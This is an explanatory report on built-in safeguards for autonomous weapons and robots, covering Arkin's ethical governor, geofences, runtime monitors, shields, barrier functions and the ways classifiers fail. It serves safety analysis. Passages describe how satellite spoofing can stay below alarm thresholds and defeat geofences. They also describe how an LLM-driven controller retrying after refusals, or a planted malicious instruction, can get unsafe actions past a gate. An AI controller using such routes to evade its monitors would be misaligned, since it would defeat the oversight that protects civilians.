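The published procedure stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point, so it minimises the harm from the bomb without checking whether a missile would do less. The Hellfire endangers civilians only within 20 feet, so four missiles might have spared the taxi. Each had a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy. If the shots are independent, four would have had a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90 percent for one bomb. A programmer could easily change the order of the search, but someone would then have to decide how much military effectiveness to give up to reduce the danger to the people in the taxi.

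### What the design guarantees

The governor is guaranteed to block every forbidden attack only if the evidence is true and complete, the coded rules forbid everything that the law and the orders forbid, the program evaluates those rules correctly, and the controller cannot fire the weapons without going through the governor.

Under these conditions the guarantee is strong. It does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers could attach the governor to a controller they do not understand or trust. In the demonstrations, the controller proposed attacking soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack.

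But the guarantee ties the command to the world only through the evidence on the blackboard, which may be wrong. Suppose the stored map of the valley leaves out a clinic that opened last week, and the governor permits an attack that damages the clinic, even though its rules are right and its program has no errors. Such an attack is part of the weapon's residual unpredictability, because the safeguard worked as designed but relied on false information.

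Arkin's group acknowledged its dependence on the sensors and called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies rely on this assumption, because the researchers supplied the necessary information in each scenario.

Operational unpredictability remains even with perfect evidence and rules, because the governor only reduces the set of possible attacks. The governor also gives the crew something new to predict, since a commander counting on a strike to protect his troops now has to anticipate whether the governor will block it.

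The researchers described the exercise as a test of feasibility, and the two demonstrations show that a programmer can turn some legal rules into logic, that a computer can apply them to a proposed attack, and that the program can output the reason for a refusal. The demonstrations do not show how often the governor would make mistakes. Even if the two missions had been a random sample of real ones, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In fact, the researchers chose the missions and wrote the rules for them. The simulator did not test the sensors, the weapon figures or the governor's response to an enemy who knows the rules and exploits them, for example by parking convoys beside hospitals.

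### The ethical adaptor and the responsibility advisor

Arkin designed the governor as one part of a larger system. Another part, the *ethical adaptor*, reacts after an attack goes worse than expected. It keeps a number called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. The number can only rise during a mission unless an operator overrides it. As it passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The aircraft can then continue only with tasks such as reconnaissance.

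In their worked example, the aircraft drops a bomb that the governor expected to harm no civilians. Ground troops discover that it killed two, and the aircraft's sensors show a badly damaged building. The adaptor calculates:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The factor 0.75 reflects the medium importance of the mission. Inside the brackets, each civilian death adds 1 point, the estimator's error about civilian deaths adds 50, and its error about the building adds 25. A death among friendly forces would have raised the total to the maximum of 100. After 57.75 points, the adaptor disables the bombs, and after a second bad attack it disables the remaining weapons.

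These weights are arbitrary, and they make the adaptor respond mainly to errors in the estimates. The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from those errors. This makes the adaptor useful against dangers that nobody listed beforehand, because a result worse than the estimate is enough to trigger it, whatever the cause. But it acts after people have died, and it depends on someone finding out about the deaths. If no ground troops had been nearby, the two deaths might never have entered the calculation.

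Before a mission, the *responsibility advisor* checks that the operator has authority and training. The operator must then read and accept every obligation to fire, one at a time, along with any prohibitions that have changed since the training, and type their name to accept responsibility.

The advisor also handles overrides. An operator can stop an attack immediately. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked requires two authorised people to agree, and the system notifies military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues doubted whether the second override should exist at all, because without it the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Including it weakens the governor's guarantee, because two people can then authorise a forbidden attack.

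Arkin's group built only part of the advisor and tested it with an experimenter acting as a new user. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. The group planned further experiments to test whether it would make operators follow the law more closely.

### What Arkin claimed

Arkin's main claim was a hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers. The abstract of his article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argued that such machines could reduce civilian casualties and damage "even if still imperfect". In the article itself, he said he did not believe that an unmanned system could be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", and he repeated this in a later article on lethal autonomous weapons.

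Arkin did not claim that his prototype was ready for use. In 2012, he and his colleagues acknowledged that machines could not yet discriminate targets accurately in most situations, although they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. They had also described the rules in the responsibility advisor as a proof of concept that might not cover everything a battlefield requires. Critics who think Arkin promised flawless machines are therefore attacking a position he rejected. His own position leaves open how many mistakes would be acceptable.

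### After 2009

The Army showed little visible interest in the finished prototype. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers usually hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", and he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the prototype. In a chapter published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA 2017), he wrote that the field was still in the early stages of basic research and that use in battle was probably "a decade or two away".

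The idea spread mainly to uses other than weapons. Arkin and a colleague adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that watches a Parkinson's patient and their caregiver. The disease can stiffen the patient's face, which makes their feelings harder for the caregiver to read. If signs such as raised voices suggest the relationship is going wrong, the robot intervenes with words or gestures. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep unmanned undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas during a search.

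Other researchers changed how the check works. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a *consequence engine*, which simulates the result of each possible action and scores it. They ran it on small robots that could leave their task to stop a person from walking into danger, whereas Arkin's 2009 governor could only block or adjust an attack that the controller had proposed. Louise Dennis and her colleagues applied *model checking*, which searches every state of a model of the program, to software that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. They verified that the software would pick a plan that broke an ethical rule only if every other available plan was worse. Like the governor's guarantee, this result depends on correct information, because the planning software has to label each plan correctly with the rules it would break.

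Newer designs often combine coded rules with trained components. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that pairs a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a check of explicit rules. Arkin's group had kept this kind of machine learning out of the ethical parts of their system so that engineers could inspect and correct every rule. A trained risk estimate may handle situations that no rule describes, but the guarantee also depends on how well the estimate works in new conditions.

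*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) keeps explicit social, legal and ethical rules and enforces them while a robot is running. In its tests, both in simulation and on a real robot, the checks caused almost no delay. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors for judging individual actions or short plans, and proposes adding up a system's deviations over a whole course of behaviour. Arkin's adaptor already kept a similar running total, though only of the harm from the system's own attacks.

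Work on weapons has continued in simulation. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) considers an imaginary autonomous weapon that has to balance proportionality against the protection of its own forces. The proposed method could let the weapon derive the weights itself by running many simulated scenarios. This would be more flexible than the fixed table of 2009, but a crew would find it harder to foresee what the weapon would permit.

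DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for work on measuring how well autonomous weapons follow legal and ethical rules. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues use the old scenario of a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi as a test case. They propose to simulate many variants of it and score a weapon on each of several principles. A score of 0 would mean the proposed use is illegal, 1 would mean it only just meets the law, and letters would mark conduct beyond what the law requires. The paper describes the method but reports no scores.

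In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) reported tests of a simulated drone from a related DARPA project. The drone searched for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 configurations, which varied the approach direction, the amount of cover and the number of civilians. It was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it scored poorly on a requirement not to mark targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

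This result supports one part of Arkin's reasoning. The drone could recognise a bystander but did not hold back because of one. Diller and colleagues list conditions for engaging a target that cover the certainty of the detection, the number of viewpoints and the consistency of the labels, but not the presence of people nearby. A governor would add that condition, and the drone's classifications were good enough in these simulations to make it useful. The researchers give the reliability of a hardware kill switch and resistance to enemy tampering as examples of what the simulations could not measure.

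The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* reports that in February 2026 the US Air Force validated a common software architecture on several models of its semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Two months later, the Air Force requested nearly $1 billion to buy the first of these aircraft. Arkin's governor remained a prototype, but the institute expects these aircraft to test suppliers' choices about legal compliance in production systems.

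## Other built-in safeguards and what each guarantees

The ethical governor can block an unlawful attack only if it has accurate and complete information about the scene. Other built-in safeguards need less information. A fuel limit needs none, a geofence needs the weapon's position, and a shield around a learned controller needs a model of how the controller's surroundings behave. A safeguard that needs little information is hard to fool, but it cannot distinguish lawful attacks from unlawful ones.

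### Physical limits

A munition comes down when it runs out of fuel, and one with a single warhead can strike only once. These limits are physical, so they hold even if the munition mislabels a target, relies on a false position or is hacked.

Suppose a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and carries fuel for 30 minutes. It can reach any point within 50 kilometres of the launcher, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If the crew load fuel for only 6 minutes, it can reach 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Cutting the flying time to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth, because area grows with the square of the distance.

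The munition is guaranteed to hit nothing outside the circle only if the engineers have measured its speed and fuel consumption correctly and the air is still. In a steady wind of 40 kilometres an hour, the 30-minute circle keeps its size but its centre moves 20 kilometres downwind, so the munition could reach a village 70 kilometres away. A careful designer would add a margin for the strongest wind in which the crew may launch.

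Restricting an autonomous weapon's payload limits the direct harm from each strike. Blanchard and colleagues list payload, range and duration among the factors that affect how hazardous such a weapon is, and note that one carrying a cluster munition is more dangerous than one with a smaller blast radius. But a small warhead guarantees only that its own explosion will be small. If it hits a fuel depot, the burning fuel may cause most of the damage. In May 2026 a stray drone crashed near an oil storage facility in the Latvian city of Rezekne, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

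A self-destruct timer detonates the warhead a set time after launch. It needs a working counter and detonator, but no information about the surroundings. It guarantees that no live warhead remains after that time, unless one of these parts fails. If 1 percent of timers were faulty, an army that fired 1,000 munitions would leave about 10 live warheads behind. Even a working timer detonates the warhead wherever the munition is, which could be above a house. A designer can avoid this by using a fuze that stops working when its battery runs out, but the explosive then stays on the ground.

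### Bounding and removing unpredictability

A safeguard *bounds* unpredictability if it rules out some outcomes for certain. To *remove* unpredictability, it would also have to let the crew foresee which of the remaining outcomes will happen. The 6-minute fuel load rules out every strike beyond 10 kilometres, but it does not help anyone foresee how the software will score a tractor 3 kilometres away.

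Bounding is still valuable. Suppose every 100 square kilometres contains one tractor that the software would mistake for a tank. The 30-minute munition could reach about 79 of these tractors and the 6-minute munition about 3. The shorter flight keeps the other 76 drivers safe from this munition and probably lowers the chance of a wrong strike. The crew still do not know whether it will strike one of the three tractors within reach. Watching the area before launch can help them foresee this, but the fuel limit only makes it practical to watch.

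The ICRC distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing what outcome it will produce. It concludes that, even with tight limits on their use, all autonomous weapons "will always display a degree of unpredictability" because their surroundings trigger them. Physical limits narrow the range of outcomes but do not change how the system works.

Physical limits are also an exception to the first premise of the argument for a lasting limit, because they do not rely on the machine's own picture of the situation. The conclusion still holds, because as long as a physical limit leaves the weapon able to attack something, the choice of target within the circle still depends on the software.

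Tight limits also make a weapon less useful. If it carries fuel for only 6 minutes, its crew must drive 20 kilometres towards a target 30 kilometres away before they can hit it. Armed forces often buy these weapons for their reach, so many will have physical limits far wider than any one mission needs.

### Geofences and time windows

A geofence can limit a weapon to a much smaller area than its fuel load does, and the crew can redraw the boundary for each mission. If engineers know that position readings can be wrong by up to 50 metres, they can move the boundary 50 metres inwards.

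A geofence guarantees that the munition will not attack while its position reading is outside the boundary. This protects people outside the boundary only if the reading is accurate. Most drones take their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam by drowning them out or spoof by sending false ones.

Navigation errors can take a drone into the wrong country. In March 2026, Ukrainian strike drones heading for Russian ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Officials and analysts named Russian jamming and spoofing as a likely cause, although very long flights also magnify small navigational errors. On 11 November, Sytas and Golubkova (2026)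 reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones had strayed into Baltic airspace.

BB.lv's *Эксперты объяснили, как Россия перенаправляет украинские дроны в сторону стран Балтии* (2026), a Russian-language article from Latvia, describes how navigation experts suspect Russian signals divert Ukrainian drones toward the Baltic states. A powerful transmitter blocks the satellite signal, and the drone's receiver searches for a new one and picks up a stronger, false signal that places the drone deeper inside Russia than it is. The drone turns west to get back on its route and flies into a NATO country. Ukraine's foreign ministry told the Kyiv Independent that Russia does this on purpose, but Military Times reported in March that the incursions might be a by-product of Russia defending its own territory.

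People had chosen these drones' targets, so the drones were not necessarily autonomous weapons, but an autonomous weapon may navigate the same way. A geofence around Russian territory would have relied on the same false position, so it would not have triggered. A physical limit on range would not have helped much either, because some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and a circle with that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres.

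Engineers can add a check that raises an alarm when the reported position jumps. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that some false signals imitate the natural drift of satellite readings and stay below the alarm threshold. An attacker who shifted the reading by one metre a second could move it 1.8 kilometres in half an hour. Another remedy is to navigate without satellites, for example with artificial intelligence that recognises the landscape, but the geofence would then depend on a trained component.

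A *time window* permits attacks only between set times, say 14:00 and 14:30, and the guarantee holds only if the clock is right. Many drones set their clocks by satellite. BB.lv cites the navigation specialist Ramsey Faragher, who says that false time codes can make a drone's computer register that ten years have passed, which may cause it to restart or lose control in flight. Such a jump forward would at least close a munition's time window, but an attacker who kept setting the clock back could hold the window open. A timer that only counts seconds from launch, without outside correction, does not have this weakness.

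### Runtime monitors with a safe fallback

A geofence only blocks commands, which may be too late if a machine is moving fast. Something then has to take over and steer it to safety. A *runtime monitor* is a simple, checkable component that tracks a complex controller and switches control to a safe fallback when the machine is about to cross a limit.

The best-known arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers originally proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has to trust, normally runs the machine. A safe controller can do only simple things, such as stopping the machine. A monitor switches control between the two.

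The monitor's rule depends on which situations the safe controller can still recover from. For example, a rover driving towards a wall at 2 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre a second every second, needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the rover can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand over control 2.2 metres from the wall. The rover will then not hit the wall, even if the high-performance controller is faulty or an attacker has taken it over.

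This guarantee assumes that the distance reading is right and that the brakes work as the engineers modelled them. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the rover needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.4 metres a second, even though the software ran as designed.

Recent tests support the design under such assumptions. Nesti and colleagues tested it on a balancing pendulum and on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and the fallback handled the trained components' unsafe behaviour. They also isolated the monitor from the neural networks on the same chip, so that an attacker who broke into the networks' operating system could not reach the controls. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) tests a version for mobile robots that follow a path. The robots stayed safe when the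 researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples. This version can choose between several safe controllers, because the untrusted controller can move the robot only where a safe one is certain to recover.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because design, testing and verification cannot individually guarantee that a learning system will encounter only behaviour that its developers anticipated, so a safeguard has to act at run time. The monitor reacts to where the machine is heading, whatever the cause, so it does not need a list of the controller's possible mistakes. But if the monitor uses the same trained perception as the controller, both may miss the same obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that duplicate components share their design faults, so designers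 should combine different algorithms or sensors.

Until release, a weapon can simply hold fire as its fallback. The rule for triggering that fallback is difficult to write. Distance and speed show when a rover is in danger, but no such measurement separates a lawful strike from an unlawful one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime filters have mainly protected the vehicle itself, from collisions or from leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted region or use too much of its remaining budget. A monitor on a munition could apply similar checks and reliably prevent a crash into a hillside, but it would still permit a controlled dive onto a bus.

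### Shields

A *shield* is a constraint layer that computes which actions could lead to trouble many steps later and blocks them. It looks further ahead than most monitors. Researchers developed shields for controllers trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

Suppose the cave drone has 12 units of charge, moving between neighbouring chambers uses 1 unit, and the shield must prevent the battery from running flat inside the cave. The shield permits a move only if the drone would still have enough charge to fly home. After six moves inwards, the drone is six chambers deep with 6 units left. A seventh would leave it with 5 units and seven chambers to cross, so the shield blocks that move and the drone has to turn back, whatever the learned controller proposes.

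*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical guarantee with two parts. A system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield never interferes with a controller that was already safe. Both parts hold only within the model. If the model omits a draught that doubles the energy needed for every move towards the cave entrance, the drone turns back at the sixth chamber as planned and stops three chambers short of the entrance.

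In many situations no action is completely safe, so designers allow a small probability of a bad outcome. Heck and colleagues show that the usual shields that allow such risk do not guarantee any overall level of safety, because they judge each step separately. Risks that look acceptable one at a time can add up to more than the limit.

They also prove that no shield can keep to such a limit without sometimes blocking a controller that was within it. Suppose the drone is equally likely to end up in passage A or passage B, each with a narrow gap that is certain to destroy it, and the designers accept a 50 percent chance of losing the drone. A controller that would enter the gap in only one of the passages is within the limit, but one that would enter it in both loses the drone every time. When the drone heads for the gap in A, the shield has no way to determine what the controller would have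 done in B. Allowing entry in both passages would let the second kind of controller exceed the limit, while blocking entry in either would interfere with a controller that was within it.

Nobody has a complete model of a battlefield, and several recent designs try to work without one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns the safety-relevant part of the model from data, allows for the worst case within its uncertainty, and guarantees safety with high confidence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a separate component to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will end safely. In a simulated city, training with this component was considerably safer than with an earlier shield that checks each step, and the controllers did their tasks equally well. Both designs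 work in more places than a classical shield, but the first replaces its firm guarantee with a statistical one, and the second replaces it with an estimate.

Still, shields prevent accidents that can continue even when a program performs well. In a grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program had to avoid slipping into lava. With a shield, it earned high rewards early in training and slipped only a few times. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

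### Shields around language models

Engineers have begun to put similar layers around language models that plan tasks for robots. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports on guardrails that check plans against formal rules and repair the unsafe ones. These guardrails cut unsafe executions from over 90 percent to under 2.5 percent.

Such figures vary with the test and the model. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reports results from a 70-case benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the language model. An existing guardrail, RoboGuard, let through 10 percent of the attacks. The paper's own method let none through and completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate set, so it was not refusing everything. But its developers ran the comparison themselves, and with no successful attacks in 70 attempts, the true rate could still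 be as high as about 4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

A shield can also interfere with the mission. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a small language model whose commands all had to pass through a shield. The shield stopped the prohibited effects, but it refused an average of 4.6 commands per harmless episode, compared with 2.4 per episode with a planted malicious instruction. There were only 12 episodes of each kind. In a larger experiment without a language model, 79 episodes had no permitted route to the goal, so a correct shield had to let the mission fail. A commander relying on such a system would want to know how often missions fail for this reason.

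Repeated attempts are a subtler problem, because they can get an unsafe action past a safeguard even when the controller is not looking for a weakness. The language model in that experiment could try a different command after each refusal. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that admits an unsafe action 5 percent of the time. If a controller submits ten different unsafe actions and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 actions, it is about 92 percent.

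The risk of mistaking a tractor for a target also accumulates when a munition scores the same tractor each time it flies past. This risk would grow more slowly than if the errors were independent, because successive pictures of one tractor look alike. But a threshold that engineers tested on single pictures may still be too low for forty minutes of pictures.

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate should certify a whole set of actions beforehand, with a stated probability that the set contains nothing unsafe. That probability then doesn't depend on which action in the set the controller picks or how often it tries. Engineers could even replace the controller without repeating the safety argument, as long as the controller can reach the actuators only through the gate.

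### Control barrier functions

Shields usually deal with separate states and actions, such as chambers and moves. A *control barrier function* does a similar job for continuous motion. The designer chooses a quantity h that measures the safety margin, for example the distance in metres between a robot's hand and a glass. It is positive when the hand is clear, zero when they touch, and negative if they overlap. The layer then permits only movements that satisfy

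dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that grows with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly the smaller it gets. If α(h) = 10h, a hand 20 centimetres from the glass may approach it at up to 2 metres a second, and a hand 5 centimetres away at up to half a metre a second. At zero distance the hand cannot move any closer, so a hand that starts clear of the glass never hits it. When the controller proposes a movement that breaks the rule, the layer substitutes the closest movement that obeys the rule.

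Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a layer, AEGIS, for robot arms controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a trained system that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. AEGIS encloses the robot's hand in one ellipsoid and the most dangerous obstacle in another, and h measures the gap between them. The researchers proved that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the software has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle.

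Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the method to protect the wrist and forearm as well, and to follow an obstacle that moves. Both projects counted how many attempts ended without a collision:

| Test | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation, hand moves but does not rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, simulation, hand moves and rotates | 17.1% | 68.9% |
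| Agarwal, simulation, six patterns of obstacle motion | 34.4% | 72.7% |
| Agarwal, real robot arm | 5 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

These are large improvements, but about a quarter of the attempts in simulation still ended in a collision. The theorem rules out collisions only if its assumptions hold, and in these attempts they did not. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors: the software picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. In some other cases, a part of the arm that the layer did not cover hit something.

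Agarwal notes that real use breaks the proof's assumptions of a fixed obstacle, exact measurements and continuous corrections. The robot estimates the obstacle's shape from a camera and corrects its movements about 20 times a second. The layer also has no certified fallback, so if no movement satisfies the inequality, it carries out the controller's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the lower collision rate as an experimental finding, not a guarantee.

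Better engineering can reduce the remaining error. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier into the process that generates the movements, and its method avoided collisions in 82.8 percent of attempts on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. But a barrier can also cause new unpredictable behavior by creating a distribution shift. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The arm avoided the obstacle but then behaved erratically.

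On a munition, h could be the distance from the aim point to the nearest known hospital, minus 300 metres. The layer would then keep the aim point at least 300 metres from every hospital on the map, but it would not account for hospitals missing from the map.

### Abstention

*Abstention* means the software takes no action when its confidence is too low. The thresholds in the munition over the valley and in the ethical governor both work this way.

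The guarantee is statistical. Scores are *calibrated* if 90 percent of the objects that score 0.9 are tanks, and likewise for every other score. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.9, the crew should expect at most 10 percent of the munition's attacks to hit something other than a tank. A threshold of 0.99 would lower this limit to 1 percent, but the munition would pass over more tanks.

Calibration depends on conditions staying as they were in testing, and an enemy can attack it directly. Nesti and colleagues point out that malicious changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. Printed patches or specially shaped objects placed in the scene can have the same effect. The software then fails to abstain when it should, because its confidence is high.

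Some systems pass doubtful cases to a person. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that can authorise a robot's task, reject it or defer it. Deferring suits a household robot, because somebody can decide whether it should go ahead. A munition without a data link cannot contact an operator, so deferring means holding fire.

Even a perfectly calibrated system cannot abstain in the right cases if the sensors do not show the difference. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for any gate that faces two situations which require different decisions. Let a be the highest probability that the gate permits something unsafe, b the probability that it fails to permit an action that would have been safe and useful, and d a measure of how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). Then

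a + b + d ≥ 1

If a truck full of soldiers and a truck full of fleeing civilians look identical to the munition, d is 0. A munition that attacks the soldiers' truck 90 percent of the time (b = 0.1) will then attack the civilians' truck just as often (a = 0.9). Further looks with the same sensors do not help if the trucks still look the same. If a better sensor raised d to 0.3, a munition that still attacked the soldiers 90 percent of the time would attack the civilians at least 60 percent of the time. The designers could instead make the munition abstain from both trucks, but then it would never attack the soldiers.

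## When the sensors are wrong

Arkin's group stated openly that the ethical governor assumes a machine can identify targets accurately, and measure its own uncertainty, despite the fog of war. The first two premises of the argument for a lasting limit challenge this assumption. They hold that safeguards act on the machine's own picture of the situation, and that this picture can be wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand.

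### How a false label passes a working governor

Suppose an aircraft with an ethical governor patrols the valley while three farmers drive their tractors along the road in a line. The sensing software classifies the line as an enemy convoy with a certainty of 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the governor records the assertion TargetDiscriminated. No prohibition applies, because there is no hospital or landmark nearby, but the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does. The only civilians on the road are the farmers, whom the software has labelled as the enemy, so the collateral damage estimator finds no civilians near the target and the governor permits the attack.

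Every part of the governor worked as its designers intended. The later checks could not catch the mistake because they all relied on the same label. The mistake even made the estimator less strict, because three civilian deaths counted as the purpose of the attack and not as harm.

### The same classifier in two places

A classifier can make many such mistakes even if it scores well in tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of other objects. In one valley it examines 1,000 objects, 50 of which are real targets. On average it flags 47.5 of the targets and 19 of the other objects, so about 29 percent of the flagged objects are errors. In a quieter valley, where only 10 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same classifier flags an average of 9.5 objects correctly and 19.8 wrongly, so the share of errors rises to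 about 68 percent.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. Let π be the share of objects that are targets (the *base rate*), s the share of targets that the software flags, and q the share of other objects that it flags. The probability that a flagged object is a target is then

sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged objects that are errors. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports this rate together with the share of targets missed, because a useful detector has to keep both low.

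A test range can hide the problem. If half the objects on the range were targets, the same classifier would flag 475 targets and 10 other objects, so only 2 percent of its flags would be wrong. A commander who relied on the test would expect a munition that attacks the first object it flags to be wrong one time in fifty, but in the quiet valley it would be wrong about two times in three.

Errors also accumulate when software monitors for a rare event. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) covers microphones that monitor areas where drones seldom appear. One of its thresholds lets the software wrongly flag 1 percent of one-second background recordings. At that rate, a day without drones would produce 864 false alarms. An autonomous weapon may act on a false alarm that a guard could check and dismiss.

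### What a confidence score means in a new place

Engineers can calibrate scores so that 90 percent of the objects that score 0.9 are targets. This should deal with the problem in the place where they calibrate the scores, but a change in the proportion of objects that are targets is enough to make the scores wrong.

In the first valley, 1 object in 20 is a target, so the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 19 before the software examines it. A calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds afterwards are 9 to 1, so the image has multiplied them by 171. In the quiet valley, the odds start at 1 to 99. The same image raises them to 171 to 99, a probability of 63 percent, but the software still reports 0.9.

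Engineers can correct the score if they know the new base rate, but a crew can rarely count the enemy's tanks and the local tractors before an attack.

A change in how things look is harder to correct for. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Snow, new camouflage or a different country can cause one. A shift can also affect a weapon that stays in one place. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a long war.

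*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, explains that a change in conditions can give wrong detections high confidence scores and correct ones low scores. The errors may differ between classes and between large and small objects, so engineers cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Standard recalibration needs labelled pictures from the new conditions, and an army will often have few from territory its enemy holds.

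Recalibration does not restore the software's ability to recognise things. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with foggy street scenes. Recalibration made a detector's scores match its performance more closely, but the detector was still worse at locating objects in fog. Recalibration would be useful in a weapon because the munition would hold fire more often when visibility was poor, but the munition would also miss more targets.

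*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports earlier findings that scores can lose their calibration under a shift in the data even where accuracy partly survives, but that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both calibration and accuracy.

### Tests in new scenes

Some of the largest measured drops in accuracy come from radar images of vehicles. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from the air with *synthetic aperture radar*, which builds pictures from radio echoes and works at night and in any weather. Of the ten recognition programs they tested, the best named the right type 96.4 percent of the time when the training and test pictures came from similar conditions. When they trained the programs on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil and tested them on vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland, accuracy fell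 to between 12.9 and 33.6 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing.

A change of viewing angle did similar damage. Programs trained on data from a radar angled 15 degrees below the horizontal were right only 8 to 21 percent of the time at 60 degrees. Changing the radar's frequency band was less damaging, and the best program still scored 89 percent.

These tests required identifying the exact vehicle type out of 40. A weapon that only has to tell tanks from trucks has an easier task and might lose less accuracy. But nobody was trying to hide the vehicles in the tests.

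Such failures happen partly because software learns from any difference between categories in its training examples, including the background. The ICRC notes that a program trained on pictures of cats on chairs may recognise cats only on chairs, or may label a chair as a cat. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this effect by blacking out the vehicles in Liu and colleagues' radar pictures. A network trained and tested on the remaining background still identified the correct vehicle 63.3 percent of the time. A similar test on an older American set of ten military vehicles gave 73.3 percent.

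The background lowered the network's accuracy in unfamiliar scenes. On complete pictures, the network was 96.8 percent accurate in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 percent accurate in new ones. When Shaya blacked out the background instead of the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose only to 30.8 percent, so the background explains only part of the drop. Shaya worked alone and used mainly one network, but the 22.8 percent falls within the range that Liu and colleagues found with ten others.

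### Camouflage and snow

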